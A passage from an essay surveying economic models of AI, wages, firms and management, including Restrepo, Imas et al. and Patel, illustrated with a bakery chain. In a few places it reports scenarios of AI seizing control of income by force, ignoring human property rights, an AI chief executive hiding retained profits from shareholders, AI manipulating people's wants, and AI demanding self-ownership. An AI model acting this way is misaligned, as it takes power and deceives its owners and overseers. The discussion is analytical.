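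Smith gives two reasons why it might not happen with AI. Governments would probably step in before people starved, and chips may be hard to make for reasons unrelated to energy. Under Rock's Law, a rule of thumb, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, while energy prices haven't changed much. This is some evidence that compute will stay scarce, but it comes from factories that people design and build. A superintelligence might find cheaper ways to make chips, and he doesn't consider how much difference that would make.

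In *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy* (August 2026), Smith wrote that the real danger was that AI would outcompete people for scarce natural resources. Data centres already used more than 7 per cent of US electricity. He suggested either redistributing income from AI or reserving enough resources for people. He favoured limiting data centres in the long run, but thought banning them now would hurt an economy that depended on building them.

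Smith's case for well-paid work therefore depends on something outside the theory of comparative advantage, such as a shortage of chips or a government that protects people's access to energy. It also depends on people owning the AI and receiving its profits, which he says he assumed throughout the essay. He separately worries that AI might one day demand to own itself.

### Restrepo's model of the whole economy

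Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out what would happen to pay across a whole economy. He starts from a list of every kind of productive work. People or computers can do each kind, and their contributions add up:

*X*(*ω*) = *L*(*ω*) + *Q*(*ω*) / *α*(*ω*)

Here *ω* is one kind of work, such as auditing, and *X* is the total amount of it. *L* is the amount that people do, *Q* is the compute that AI uses for it, and *α* is the compute needed to replace one unit of human work. In the earlier example, *α* is a twentieth of an AI-hour for each hour of human auditing.

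Restrepo assumes that AGI arrives and that the amount of compute grows without limit. AGI arriving means that every *α* eventually becomes finite, so enough compute can do any kind of work. This includes physical work, which AI does by controlling machines, and even therapy, where he thinks enough compute could make up for the missing human touch. He doesn't assume that automating everything is worth the cost.

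He then distinguishes between bottleneck work and supplementary work. The economy can't keep growing unless the amount of bottleneck work also grows or its price rises without limit. Likely examples include producing energy, delivering goods, advancing science and making decisions. People value supplementary work, but the amount of it can stay fixed while the economy grows. He suggests crafts, hospitality, judging court cases and perhaps academic economics as examples.

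His first result is that AI eventually does at least part of all bottleneck work. People and AI can each specialise at first, as comparative advantage suggests, but this ends once there is more AI than its specialty needs. Suppose a million people do audits, AI writes reports, and every client needs ten reports and one audit. The people complete 500,000 audits an hour, which calls for 5 million reports, and 50,000 copies of the AI can write those. Any further copies would write reports that nobody wants, so they have to start auditing too, and the people can carry on auditing beside them.

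After AI has taken on all the bottleneck work, total output *Y* is:

*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + the sum of CEU(*s*) × *H*(*s*)) + *N*

*A* is the output from one more unit of compute, and *Q* is now the economy's total compute. *H*(*s*) is the number of people with skill *s*. CEU(*s*), their "compute-equivalent units", is the compute needed to replace one of them in the most compute-intensive task their skill allows. The sum covers people who compete directly with AI. *N* is what people with other skills add, mainly through supplementary work that AI doesn't do.

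In the example, ten reports take AI a tenth of an hour and one audit takes another tenth, so AI can produce five complete sets an hour. The million people are worth 50,000 AI-hours, and there is no supplementary work, so the equation becomes *Y* = 5 × (*Q* + 50,000). Before AI, people's skills and tools would normally have multiplied each other's effect. Here compute and labour are added together, so more compute no longer makes a person more productive.

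### Why pay stays above zero while the labour share disappears

A person who competes with AI earns *A* × CEU(*s*), the value of the compute she saves. In the example this is 5 × 0.05, or a quarter of a set per hour. She still earns something because the compute that would replace her has other uses. People in supplementary work earn less than the value of the compute that could replace them, since otherwise it would be profitable to automate their jobs. Restrepo says this work isn't automated because so many people are available to do it that their wages are too low to justify using the compute.

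Pay then stops growing with the economy. With 50,000 AI copies, the million people receive half of all income. With 950,000 copies, output is ten times as high, but the people's hourly pay still buys a quarter of a set, so their share of income falls to 5 per cent. That share approaches zero as compute grows.

Restrepo puts the computing power of the world's computers at about 10^21 operations a second, and that of a human brain at perhaps 10^15 to 10^18. By this measure, eight billion people still have between 8,000 and 8 million times as much computing power as all the machines. But he cites an estimate that machines could reach 10^54 operations a second in the very long run, which would make human brains a negligible share of the total. These comparisons are extremely rough, because the compute needed to replace a worker could be very different from the amount in her brain.

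Restrepo also shows that workers as a group earn at least as much as before AGI. If they didn't, some of them could set up a zone without AI and produce things as before. In the example, a person working without AI needs ten hours to write ten reports and two hours to do an audit, so an hour's work earns a twelfth of that set. With AI, an hour's work earns a quarter of it. Some workers can still earn less than before, because the result is about total pay.

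The equations also imply that the auditor's pay depends less on how far AI outperforms people than on whether some of her work remains relatively hard for AI. If AI became ten times better at everything, she would save only a tenth as much compute, but each unit of compute would produce ten times as much, so her pay would still buy a quarter of a set. If AI became ten times better only at audits, she would switch to writing reports and her pay would fall to an eleventh of a set.

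All of this assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. Restrepo acknowledges that his argument fails if production also needs something like land, because people in the zone without AI would have to compete with the AI economy for it. He thinks the danger is limited, partly because AI would help increase the supply of land and energy. Even if it didn't, total income from wages, land and similar resources would rise. That is reassuring mainly for people who own some land, since a tenant could lose as much from higher rents as her landlord gained.

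Pay can also rise if AI does scientific research. In an extension of the model, part of the compute goes to science, which makes everything else more productive, including people. The extension assumes that new ideas get harder to find as technology advances. If compute grows by 10 per cent a year and the difficulty of research is middling (2 in the model's notation), technology improves by 5 per cent a year and output grows by 15 per cent. Under the model's equation, pay would then grow by 5 per cent a year. After 50 years, pay would be about 11 times as high and output about 1,080 times.

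The disagreement with Smith is therefore narrower than it first appears. In Restrepo's basic model, the value of an extra unit of compute settles at a constant level, so pay does too, and Smith is wrong to expect pay to rise without limit. If science is automated, Smith could be right that pay keeps rising, but almost all income would still go to the owners of compute.

Restrepo's title refers to the economy's need for human work, not to pay. He writes that if half of all people stopped working today, the economy would collapse, whereas in the AGI economy "we would not be missed".

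### What happens when AI takes over the last task

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, which Smith summarises at the end of his essay, models wages during the transition to full automation. In the model, AI takes over more and more tasks, and highly paid specialists crowd into the ones it can't yet do. As long as a few tasks still require people, wages can rise without limit, because everything the machines produce depends on those tasks. When machines take over the last one, wages suddenly collapse, though not to zero.

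According to Smith, whether wages soar or collapse depends on an edge case. Current wages are therefore a poor guide to what is coming. A skilled worker might get a large pay rise every year until AI learned to do the last part of her job. Korinek and Suh also find that scarce land or energy could lower wages in the long run, while innovation by AI could raise them.

Restrepo finds a similar collapse in wages when algorithms, rather than compute, limit automation. Firms have plenty of compute, so they automate each task as soon as AI can do it. A worker can move to other tasks she has the skill to do until none are left, and her pay then drops to the value of the compute that replaces her.

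In his model, the transition is much gentler if AI can already do the work but there aren't enough chips. Firms first automate the tasks that need the least compute, and people gradually move to the others. Each person's pay falls for a while when AI takes over some of her tasks, but it never drops suddenly, and total wages rise throughout. By the time firms automate her most compute-intensive task, her pay has already reached the cost of the compute that could do it. The economy could therefore reach the same final state after a crash in wages, if good algorithms come last, or after a long boom, if enough chips come last.

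If superintelligence arrived through a sudden jump in capability, the outcome would probably be closer to the crash, unless it needed so much compute that few firms could afford it.

### A human economy beside an AI economy

Restrepo uses the zone without AI only to prove a point about wages. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) describe a future in which something like it exists. They define transformative AI as technology that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than people, without human help.

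In one model, production needs both physical equipment, such as chips and robots, and thinking, which people or AI can do. As long as some essential tasks need a person, people keep a substantial share of income in the long run, because AI makes everything else plentiful and human work becomes scarce. Once transformative AI can do all the essential tasks, people's share of income from work tends to zero. The share that goes to AI software also tends to zero, since software can quickly spread to all available hardware. Nearly all income goes to the owners of chips, robots and other equipment, who are far fewer than the people who live on wages, as Trammell and Patel also stress.

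They then drop the assumption that people control the AI's income. Managers might gradually give AI this control to increase profits and market share, or the AI might take it by force. Either way, the AI could then buy its own equipment. If it respects people's property, two economies grow side by side. People keep working with the equipment they own, perhaps with simpler AI as a tool. The AI economy grows much faster and keeps all the gains, so the human share of the total shrinks toward zero. Growiec and colleagues add that inequality among people might be fairly low, since they would live in a slow-growing economy where human work still mattered.

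People running ordinary businesses are easier to picture in this future than in any other these models describe. A woman could own a bakery, decide what to bake and employ bakers, because the superintelligence would be working for itself and not for her competitors. The human economy could even grow while its share of the total economy fell towards zero.

But it isn't clear why the two economies would stay separate. If nearly all income goes to the owners of equipment, people who rented their chips and robots to the AI economy could share in its growth, and might earn far more than they would by using them in a human-run firm. The human share would shrink to nothing only if people kept their equipment for their own slow businesses, if AI refused to deal with them on normal terms, or if people saved less than AI did. Growiec and colleagues deliberately leave markets and preferences unspecified,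 so their model doesn't settle which would happen. They describe the two-economy future in words alongside the model and don't derive it from people's choices.

They also doubt that a human economy and an AI economy could coexist stably. Both would need energy, land and minerals from the same planet, and a sufficiently capable AI might decide to ignore human property rights and take everything. The bakery's survival would depend on the AI choosing not to take the resources it uses, or not wanting them.

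### Managers and founders in these models

These models cover work in which each worker's output adds to the total. If two people each do half an audit, they complete one audit, so even a very slow auditor is worth something. Management often doesn't work this way. A bakery chain has only one price list and one plan for new shops, so a person who decides on them does so in place of the AI rather than in addition to it.

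In the earlier bakery chain example, an AI manager cost 120,000 pounds a year and brought in an extra 90,000. The owner can afford to pay a human manager at most 30,000 pounds instead, which is the cost of the AI minus the income she would lose by not using it. If compute gets cheaper and the AI costs 50,000, the limit falls to minus 40,000 pounds, so the manager would have to pay the owner for the job. An auditor's pay never goes below zero in this way, as long as her audits are sound.

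Comparative advantage therefore protects managers less well than it protects many of their staff. An owner could still manage the chain herself and give up 40,000 pounds a year. If she also owned a lot of compute, she would hardly notice the loss. Her bakeries would then be partly a hobby, and she could keep them going for as long as she could afford the rent.

Restrepo's model implies that people would make a shrinking fraction of all decisions, even if every human manager kept a job. He lists decision-making among the likely bottlenecks, so the amount of it has to keep growing with the economy, but the number of human hours doesn't grow with compute. The model doesn't include firms, so it can't show whether the decisions left to people would be important or trivial.

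Restrepo's model has no role for founders either. Competition in the model means that all income goes to compute and labour, which leaves no profit for someone who starts a new business. Restrepo also assumes a complete list of productive work from the start, so nobody has to discover that a town lacks a good bakery or that people would pay for a service that doesn't exist yet. Hendrickson does expect new kinds of work to appear, because he thinks low wages would encourage people to look for new uses for human labour, but he doesn't explain why a superintelligence wouldn't find them first.

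## Economic models of firms staffed or managed by AI

Unlike Restrepo, some economists include firms in their models, often starting from Coase's question of why firms exist. If directing work inside a firm can be cheaper than buying it on the market, it is puzzling that one firm doesn't make everything. Frank Knight pointed out in 1933 that the chance of monopoly profit gives firms a "powerful incentive to continuous and unlimited expansion".

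Coase's explanation was that co-ordination gets harder as a firm grows. The owner of one bakery can see the queue and the ovens herself. With eight bakeries she relies on what her managers tell her, and with 800 she relies on summaries of summaries, written by people who may slant them to win promotion. At some size, the confusion added by another shop loses her more money than the shop earns. Later economists added other obstacles, such as bureaucracy and the difficulty of passing on knowledge that people can't put into words. Hadfield and Koh noted that AI agents might not share these human limits.

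Managers are employed largely to deal with these obstacles by passing on information, settling disputes and making sure people are working. If AI removes the obstacles, it could eliminate managers' jobs while leaving some of the people they manage in work.

### How coordination limits the size of a firm

Imas and colleagues built a model around this idea. Every worker, human or AI, has some competence, meaning skill at the tasks themselves, and some coordination, meaning the ability to work well with others. In their worked example, each worker in a firm of *m* workers produces:

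*L* × e^(1.75 × *m* / (1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)^*c* / (1 + *m*)

*L* is the firm's competence and *c* is the average coordination of its workers. The exponential term represents the gains from dividing up the work, which rise quickly while the firm is small and then level off. The term (1 + *m*)^*c* is what each worker gains by building on colleagues' work. Dividing by 1 + *m* reflects how each worker has to split their attention among those colleagues.

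Growth raises output per worker as long as the proportional gain from dividing the work, 1.75 / (1 + *m*)², is larger than the loss from strained attention, (1 − *c*) / (1 + *m*). They are equal at the firm's best size:

*m* = 1.75 / (1 − *c*) − 1

The best firm size is 6 workers when coordination is 0.75, 34 when it is 0.95 and 174 when it is 0.99. The best size grows without limit as coordination approaches 1. Above 1, a larger firm always produces more per worker than a smaller one.

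Competence doesn't appear in this formula. If every worker became ten times as skilled, the firm would produce ten times as much with the same number of workers. Imas and colleagues picked 1.75 for illustration and concede that their formula is a little "ad hoc", so the sizes aren't estimates. The more general result is that better skills raise output per worker, while better coordination changes how large a firm can usefully get.

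### Why a team can beat a better worker

The example has six coders, six writers and two coordinators, who could be making software and its documentation. A coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores the reverse. Because a firm needs both skills, the model combines its workers' average scores in each with a harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low. A firm of six coders has a competence of 2 / (1/9 + 1/1), or 1.8. A firm of three coders and three writers averages 5 at each task, which gives a competence of 5. Each worker in the mixed firm produces 13.8 units, compared with 5.0 in the firm of coders.

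A coordinator scores 1 at both tasks, but her coordination is 0.97, compared with 0.75 for the specialists. Adding her to six specialists raises the group's average coordination to 0.78 and its best size to about 7. She would come last in any test of individual skill, but she earns 2.41, on a scale where a copy of an AI costs 1 and a person who stays out of work gets 0.25. She is the nearest thing in the model to a human manager, although she has no authority over anyone, because Imas and colleagues don't model who gives orders to whom.

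Now suppose an AI scores 4 at both tasks. Its competence is 4, more than twice that of any person in the example. But a firm of its copies also has a competence of 4, because the copies share the same weaknesses. If the copies coordinate no better than the specialists do, the team of coders and writers produces more per worker. Imas and colleagues call this advantage "mosaic intelligence".

The advantage depends on the assumption that firms can rent only one AI model. If suppliers offered one model that was excellent at coding and another at writing, firms could combine them just as they combine people. Mosaic intelligence also gives people no advantage over a superintelligence, which by the economic model's definition is better than any mix of human skills.

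### Four kinds of AI

Imas and colleagues then add four kinds of AI to this economy. Firms can sell in a large market, where buyers would take as much as people alone could make, or in a small one, where buyers want at most 200 units.

| | AI's skill at each task | AI's coordination | AI firms in the large market | Specialists with work, and their pay | Coordinators with work, and their pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
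| No AI | – | – | – | 12, at 4.15 | 2, at 2.41 |
| Minimal AGI | 1.69 | 0.78 | About 7 copies each | 12, at 2.90 | 2, at 1.30 |
| Supercompetent AI | 12 | 0.78 | About 7 copies each | 12, at 0.39 | 2, at 0.48 |
| Supercooperative AI | 1.69 | 1.60 | One giant firm | 12, at 0.41 | About 1, at 0.25 |
| Superintelligence | 12 | 1.05 | One giant firm | 12, at 0.27 | None |

Minimal AGI matches the average person who works alone. Nobody loses a job to it, but pay falls because firms can copy the AI whenever they want more output, which makes human skill less scarce.

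Supercompetent AI is better than everyone at both tasks but works with others only about as well as the average person. It is the only one of the four kinds with which human coordinators earn more than specialists. These coordinators join firms of AI copies, where slightly better coordination raises the output of many already very productive workers. They still earn much less than they did before.

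Supercooperative AI has ordinary skills but coordination above 1, so its firms get more productive as they grow. One such firm takes over the large market. About half the coordinators lose their jobs because the AI no longer needs help working with its own copies. In the model, managers are therefore most valuable relative to their colleagues when AI is skilled but bad at teamwork.

The specialists' falling pay looks worse than it is, as the auditor's did in the earlier example. In every row, an hour's pay buys about 14 units of what they make, at the price their firm receives. But it buys less and less compute, and less of anything else that hasn't become cheaper.

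Real AI firms would probably not grow without limit. Imas and colleagues mention regulation, competition between AI suppliers, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts as constraints. In another version of their model, the giant firm later shrinks, because AI that coordinates even better needs fewer copies to make everything buyers want. They stress that all these scenarios follow from their assumptions and are not forecasts.

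Current AI systems seem well short of the threshold. Imas and colleagues cite measurements by Ord (2026) in which output grew with the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, so a hundred agents would produce only about 9 to 23 times as much as one. These figures probably understate a team's value because they leave out how much sooner it finishes. Imas and colleagues also cite studies in which groups of AI agents failed at 41 to 87 per cent of tasks, partly because they lost information when handing work over.

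If this model is right, firms should be getting smaller now, because AI raises competence more than coordination. There is some evidence of this, as start-ups built around AI employ about 25 per cent fewer people than similar young companies and have flatter hierarchies. But there could also be simpler explanations, such as founders who are short of money using AI to put off hiring.

### When human firms disappear suddenly

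In the table, people accept work for as little as 0.25. Imas and colleagues also consider what happens if people won't work for less than 1, the cost of an AI copy. They fix the AI's skill at 4 for both tasks and gradually raise its coordination from 0.80.

At first, all twelve specialists have work. When the AI's coordination reaches about 0.85, its best firm has about 11 copies, each producing 13.8 units. A person in a six-person human firm produces the same amount at the same cost. With any further improvement, AI-only firms are cheaper, the human firms close and all twelve specialists lose their jobs. The AI replaces them because it can work in larger firms, although it is still less competent than the human teams and worse at coordination than the best human coordinators.

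Displacement is gradual if firms do best by mixing people and AI. In another example, the AI's coordination is fixed at 0.96, and as its skill rises from 3 to about 3.3, one mixed firm gradually cuts its specialists from about 4.6 to zero. (The model allows fractions of a worker.) Mixed firms make sense when people and AI are good at different tasks. If one group is both more productive and better at coordination, mixing usually dilutes its advantages, so people and AI work in separate firms and the weaker firms can fail all at once.

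A bakery chain that pairs human bakers with an AI planner might therefore replace its bakers one by one. If a fully automated chain opens across the road instead, the human-run chain might keep its whole staff until the month it closes. Employment would then not fall before the closure, but pay might. In the sudden case, the specialists' pay falls from 1.14 to 1 before they lose their jobs. Imas wrote in November 2026 that AI's effects would probably appear in wages before they appeared in employment or market structure.

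### Human firms beside a superintelligence

Surprisingly, people still run businesses in the last row of the table. One giant AI firm supplies the large market, but the twelve specialists work in two human-only firms of six, which make about 165 of the 187 units sold in the small market. Neither firm has a coordinator, so they resemble small partnerships of coders and writers more than companies with a chief executive. Like every firm in the model, they earn only enough to cover their costs.

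Their survival depends on the assumptions that the market is too small for the AI to benefit from its advantage in large firms, that people will work for about a quarter of what an AI copy costs, and that the superintelligence is only slightly superhuman, with a skill of 12 compared with 9 for the best people.

Under these assumptions, the human firms survive only narrowly. The specialists earn 0.27, barely more than the 0.25 at which they would stop working. The model's formulas imply that if the AI's skill were 14, or if its compute were a tenth cheaper, an AI-only firm could supply the small market for less than people could at their minimum pay. Both human firms would then close. Imas and colleagues say the example describes outcomes around the threshold of superintelligence, and they don't consider human employment beyond it. They also prove that, under some technical conditions, every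 firm uses only AI if the AI is better than any mix of people and costs no more than the lowest pay people will accept.

The example still suggests that human-run firms might last longest in small markets, where an owner has little to gain from scale, and when their owners don't need much money from them. A village bakery might qualify if its owner had another income. But it would survive because compute was expensive or because she expected little income from it, and compute prices could fall quickly if AI helped to design and build chips.

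### People as the ones who check

Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that once AI can do most work, the scarce input is the human time needed to check that work. Automation gets cheaper as compute does, but the cost of checking depends on how fast people can read and think, and on how long they have to wait for results.

Suppose an AI manager makes 400 decisions a day about a bakery chain's prices, orders and staff schedules, and the owner has time to check 40, or 10%. If a new version makes 4,000 decisions a day, she can check only 1%. She can limit the AI to 40 decisions a day and fall behind her competitors, or let it carry out the rest unchecked and hope those decisions are sound.

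Catalini, Hui and Wu recommend organising firms like a sandwich, in which people decide what they want, machines do the work, and people check the results and take responsibility for them. They expect human work to consist of verifying and insuring what AI does, settling conflicts between values, and working on problems so new that nobody has useful data about them. In reply to Restrepo, they say people "will indeed be missed", because they think a great deal of unchecked AI output would only look valuable.

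However, their own account gives reasons to doubt that firms would keep human checkers. A firm that skips the checks gets all of the savings but bears only part of the harm. Automating junior work also removes the jobs in which people learn to be experts, and the remaining experts produce the training data for their replacements. Without intervention, these forces lead to what they call a "Hollow Economy", in which measured output soars but less and less of it is what people wanted. The market could therefore get rid of human managers even if society badly needed them. This makes the argument a better case for regulation than a prediction that people will stay in charge.

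A firm might also have one AI check another, but Catalini, Hui and Wu argue that both systems would probably have the same blind spots, so the second would approve the first one's mistakes. This is a serious problem if the checker is a copy of the same model, but less so if different companies trained the two systems on different data. It is hard to see why people would check better than a superintelligence, since checking is a kind of thinking. A bakery owner could still judge whether she liked the bread, but the firm could get that judgment from any customer. Catalini, Hui and Wu write mainly about systems they expect to transform the economy within one or two years, and they admit that even work at the edge of human knowledge may shrink as AI gets better at simulating the world.

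### Who should decide last

Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Zhong (2025) that compares human and AI reviewers more precisely. It applies to yes-or-no decisions with a known right answer. Each reviewer's score is the chance of correcting an error divided by the chance of introducing a new one. Reviewers with higher scores should decide later.

Suppose the bakery's manager corrects 60 per cent of the AI's errors and spoils 5 per cent of its good decisions, for a score of 12 (60 divided by 5). An AI reviewer corrects 80 per cent of the errors but spoils 10 per cent of the good decisions, for a score of 8. The manager should have the final say, even though the AI reviewer catches more errors. If a better AI reviewer still corrects 80 per cent of the errors but spoils only 1 per cent of the good decisions, its score is 80, and it should have the final say instead.

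Hadfield and Koh think the final decision-makers would probably be human at present, but that there is "nothing inevitable about this". Further progress could make AI the final decision-maker or leave people out of decisions entirely. They mention a fact-checking experiment in which AI alone did better than people and AI together. The experiment covered a single task, and running a company involves many decisions with no known right answer, but the result shows that adding a human reviewer can make a decision worse.

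These models leave open how much a firm would lose if it had to let people make the final decisions. Knowing this would help to settle how long owners might choose to keep human managers. An owner may accept losing one per cent of her profits to keep the final say, but probably not half.

### Firms with an AI chief executive

*What fully automated firms will look like*, a January 2025 essay by the AI podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, describes a firm with no human managers. Patel imagines that Google replaces its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The copies set the strategy for every product, review every change to the code and answer every customer. A central version, "mega-Sundar", absorbs whatever they learn.

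Patel thinks it might be worth spending 100 billion dollars a year on compute for Mega-Sundar, an AI chief executive. Mega-Sundar could simulate how regulators would respond to a takeover and then compare a thousand alternative strategies. On this view, the chief executive's job is especially attractive to automate because a slightly better decision at the top can be worth billions. The bakery arithmetic in the previous section also supports automating the top job, though people often expect such jobs to be the last to go.

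He also expects AI firms to evolve in a way that today's companies can't, because the people and culture of a successful company can't be copied. An AI firm could make a hundred complete copies of itself, give each its own money and industry, and keep the ones that did well. Even if human managers were as good as AI ones at first, they might fall behind because their methods spread much more slowly.

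By Coase's reasoning, such firms would be much larger than today's. Hadfield and Koh add that an AI firm's agents could all learn from the data each one produces, which gives large firms a further advantage. They also cite a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which an economy shifts suddenly from many specialised firms to a few that operate across many industries. This happens as maintaining unrelated skills gets cheaper for firms and different markets come to need similar skills.

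Patel doubts that a single firm would take over everything. Drawing on an essay by the writer Gwern Branwen, he argues that a firm's internal plans need an outside test, which profits and losses provide. A firm without competitors could stop making what its customers want without finding out. This seems a good reason for an owner or a government to keep several firms going, but it doesn't show that competition would preserve them. The number of firms left would matter a great deal to human managers, because if a dozen conglomerates produced nearly everything, even a law requiring every company to be headed by a person would protect few jobs.

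A reader on the Dwarkesh Podcast site objected that compute would be too scarce for firms like this. The reader roughly estimated that all the AI data centres in the United States could run only tens of millions of AI workers. A firm with a fixed budget could give it all to one agent or split it among several. Several agents would finish sooner but waste some of the budget communicating with each other, and the reader expected most firms to choose the single agent. Another commenter replied that communication would use almost no resources and that there would eventually be enough compute for billions of AIs.

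This dispute is about the quantity that Imas and colleagues call coordination. Patel assumes that copies of an AI can share their thoughts directly, with almost no misunderstanding. If he is right, the best size of a firm has no obvious limit. If the current measurements are a better guide, his giant firms are much further away, and human managers may be useful for some time for getting AI agents to work together. Patel is only 25 per cent sure that his essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

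People still own the company in Patel's essay. *Looking back from 2041* describes a similar future in which many companies keep a human board and a few human employees but have effectively no human managers. Coase's managers had to worry about employees with interests of their own. Patel thinks copies of one AI would largely remove that problem inside the firm but worsen it between the firm and its shareholders. The AI chief executive would know everything about the business, while the shareholders would know "roughly nothing". They could judge it by the profits it paid them, as many shareholders do now, but if it tried to keep more for its own purposes, they would have to discover this from accounts it had prepared.

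## The charge that economists assume the answer

In most of the models so far, AI can do every task, but the rest of the economy stays familiar. People buy what firms sell, owners receive the profits, and courts presumably still enforce leases. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (February 2026) that economists usually carry such features over from today's economy without noticing. He thinks this often leaves readers more confused than if they had admitted that the subject is hard to think about.

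Kulveit says economists compress a very complicated world into about ten numbers and a few equations. He thinks the mathematics is usually right and the hard part is choosing what to keep. He suspects that economists often reach a conclusion by intuition and then pick assumptions that lead to it. So many models are possible that someone with different intuitions could have reached a different conclusion with equally correct mathematics.

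### Five assumptions and what depends on them

Standard models ultimately measure value by what people want. If AIs owned property and had goals of their own, they could spend money too, and a firm could prosper without human customers. In the model by Imas and colleagues, some human firms survive beside a superintelligence because their market is too small to suit a giant AI firm. AI buyers would threaten those firms because they could make that market large.

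One of Byrnes's readers doubted that AIs could be consumers in this sense. Byrnes replied that some people also spend their money on ambitious projects, and that an AI could do the same. Jeff Bezos, for example, spends about 2 billion dollars a year on his rocket company. The reader thought this would matter only if the AI's spending differed from what its owners wanted, since otherwise its gains and losses would be theirs. That seems right, because an obedient AI that buys flour for a bakery is acting as part of the bakery rather than as a separate consumer.

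Economists also tend to treat people's wants as fairly stable. Kulveit compares people living beside a much more capable AI to a five-year-old with her parents, who can often change what she wants just by pointing out consequences or showing her something new. Many arguments for human-run businesses assume that founders will prefer to stay in charge, that customers will want a human baker, or that people will at least set the goals. These arguments rely on wants that AI doesn't shape. If an AI had talked a bakery owner into every one of her goals, she would hardly be running the business.

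AI could distort the market without changing what people want. Hadfield and Koh explain that mistakes by AI shoppers don't distort prices if each buyer has little effect on prices and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. If a million households use the same assistant and it slightly favours large chains, the mistakes don't average out. A village bakery could then close even though its customers preferred its bread.

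Economists usually take property rights for granted in their models as well. Kulveit points out that a property right is often a row in a database, which means something only while a state can and will enforce it. A baker who runs her shops at a loss because she enjoys it depends on that enforcement, and so do the owners of compute who receive nearly all the income in Restrepo's model. Without it, people could lose both the profits and the final say, even if they still held the shares on paper.

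The distinction between labour and capital could fail too. A tractor makes a farmer more productive, but it makes few decisions and can't learn a new trade. An economist who classes AI as capital may therefore picture a person directing it and conclude that better AI makes human founders more productive. But AI could be copied like a machine while learning and deciding like a person. Kulveit adds that people might own AIs as ordinary equipment, or more like slaves, or that the AIs might own themselves. An economics professor who commented on similar criticisms prefers to divide production into physical work and information processing, whoever or whatever does them. Growiec and colleagues use such a division in their model, which has no role reserved for human managers.

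Finally, a model of competition has to specify how many competitors there are, which is unclear if AIs can copy themselves, split and merge. The argument that competition forces owners to defer to AI requires real rivals, so it fails if all the AI-run bakeries amount to a single firm.

### Ten assumptions at 60 per cent each

Kulveit calls a consideration crucial if it can reverse a result. Suppose an analysis takes the usual view on ten crucial considerations, and each view has a 60 per cent chance of being right. Multiplying the ten chances together gives about 0.006, so he says the analysis holds in only 0.6 per cent of possible worlds.

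This calculation requires the ten assumptions to be independent, but many of them depend on whether AI stays under its owners' control. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that it does, and that each assumption has a 95 per cent chance of holding if AI stays under control and a 25 per cent chance if it doesn't. Each assumption still has a 60 per cent chance overall, but the chance that all ten hold is about 30 per cent, roughly fifty times Kulveit's figure.

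The calculation also requires that the result fail if any one assumption is false. The prediction that people's share of income will shrink, for example, probably doesn't depend on whether their tastes are stable. If only three of the ten assumptions matter to a conclusion, the figure rises to 22 per cent, even if the assumptions are independent. A conclusion can also be true for a reason its author didn't think of.

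The same arithmetic also counts against the critics. Byrnes's argument that AIs would found and run almost all companies has five premises in the version given earlier. If each had a 60 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only 8 per cent. The calculation is a good reason to distrust long chains of assumptions, but 0.6 per cent isn't an estimate of how likely any particular model is to be right.

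Kulveit accepts narrow models with a clearly stated scope. He objects when someone builds one and then presents it as a forecast, often in a blog post or tweet that leaves out the caveats. This is a fair complaint about much of the public debate, but it applies less to Restrepo or to Imas and colleagues, who state their main assumptions.

Some assumptions also conflict, which would make the true figure lower than 0.6 per cent. Kulveit cites the argument from comparative advantage, which treats an AI's time as scarce even if anyone can copy the AI. With copying, having an AI do one more task costs only the price of another copy, and Kulveit says human pay could fall to a ten-thousandth of the minimum wage, which is less than a tenth of a cent an hour at the US federal minimum of $7.25.

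He adds that frictions could reduce the value of human work to nothing. Five-year-olds, apart from child actors, are not employable in a modern economy, presumably because supervising them costs more than they produce. Adults could end up in the same position among machines that think much faster and exchange thoughts in a form people can't read. This is a better objection to Restrepo's prediction of positive wages than the ease of copying AI, because his model already allows for unlimited compute. The objection applies especially to managers, because everyone else has to wait for their decisions.

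### Byrnes's four errors

Byrnes makes a similar complaint in *Four ways learning Econ makes people dumber re: future AI* (2025). He later said he would tone the post down slightly next time, for example by writing "worse" instead of "dumber" in its first sentence. He defines AGI as chips, software and robots that can do what ambitious adults do, including founding and running companies. An economist who accepts this definition has accepted that AI could run a bakery chain, but not that the chain's owner would let it do so.

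The first error is to rely on the words "labour" and "capital", which Byrnes criticises for much the same reasons as Kulveit.

The second is to expect the market for AGI to settle at a stable price. When a population grows, people find more to do, so wages needn't fall. When factories make more of a product, they usually learn to make it more cheaply. Both would apply to artificial workers. Their work would stay valuable as they became cheaper to make, so firms would keep making more of them. Byrnes compares this to a cyanobacterium, in effect a tiny factory that can build a copy of itself in a day.

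A reader replied that a market can balance supply and demand at every moment and still grow, and that shortages of chips or electricity could raise costs. Byrnes expects AGIs to invent designs that avoid most shortages, since brains run on sugar, water and oxygen. The reader seems right about the theory, since in Restrepo's basic model compute grows without limit while the value of each unit settles at a constant level. But Byrnes may well be right that economists' experience is a poor guide to how fast the growth would be.

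The third error is using GDP to measure how much the world has changed. Byrnes thinks the world could become unrecognisable while GDP grew fairly slowly, for example if the new technology was cheap and regulation kept other things expensive. GDP is an even worse guide to who runs companies. If an AI replaces the manager of a bakery chain, and the chain's profits and wage bill stay the same, it still adds the same amount to GDP.

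Byrnes considers the fourth error the most important. Economics courses teach that trade makes both sides better off than isolation, but a stronger party may gain more by killing the other and taking its property. He thinks people who know some colonial history naturally ask what AGIs would want and who would have the weapons, and that economics students learn to stop asking. This charge is unfair to Growiec and colleagues, who consider an AI that ignores human property rights. But Byrnes is right that there is a serious gap in any argument that people would keep their businesses because AIs could profit from trading with them.

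### The Moon and the labour market

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, thought economics was mostly irrelevant to superintelligence. In *The Robots, AI, and Unemployment Anti-FAQ* (2013), he compared asking how a superintelligence would affect the labour market to asking how US–Chinese trade would change if the Moon crashed into the Earth. He wrote that there would be effects, "but you'd be missing the point".

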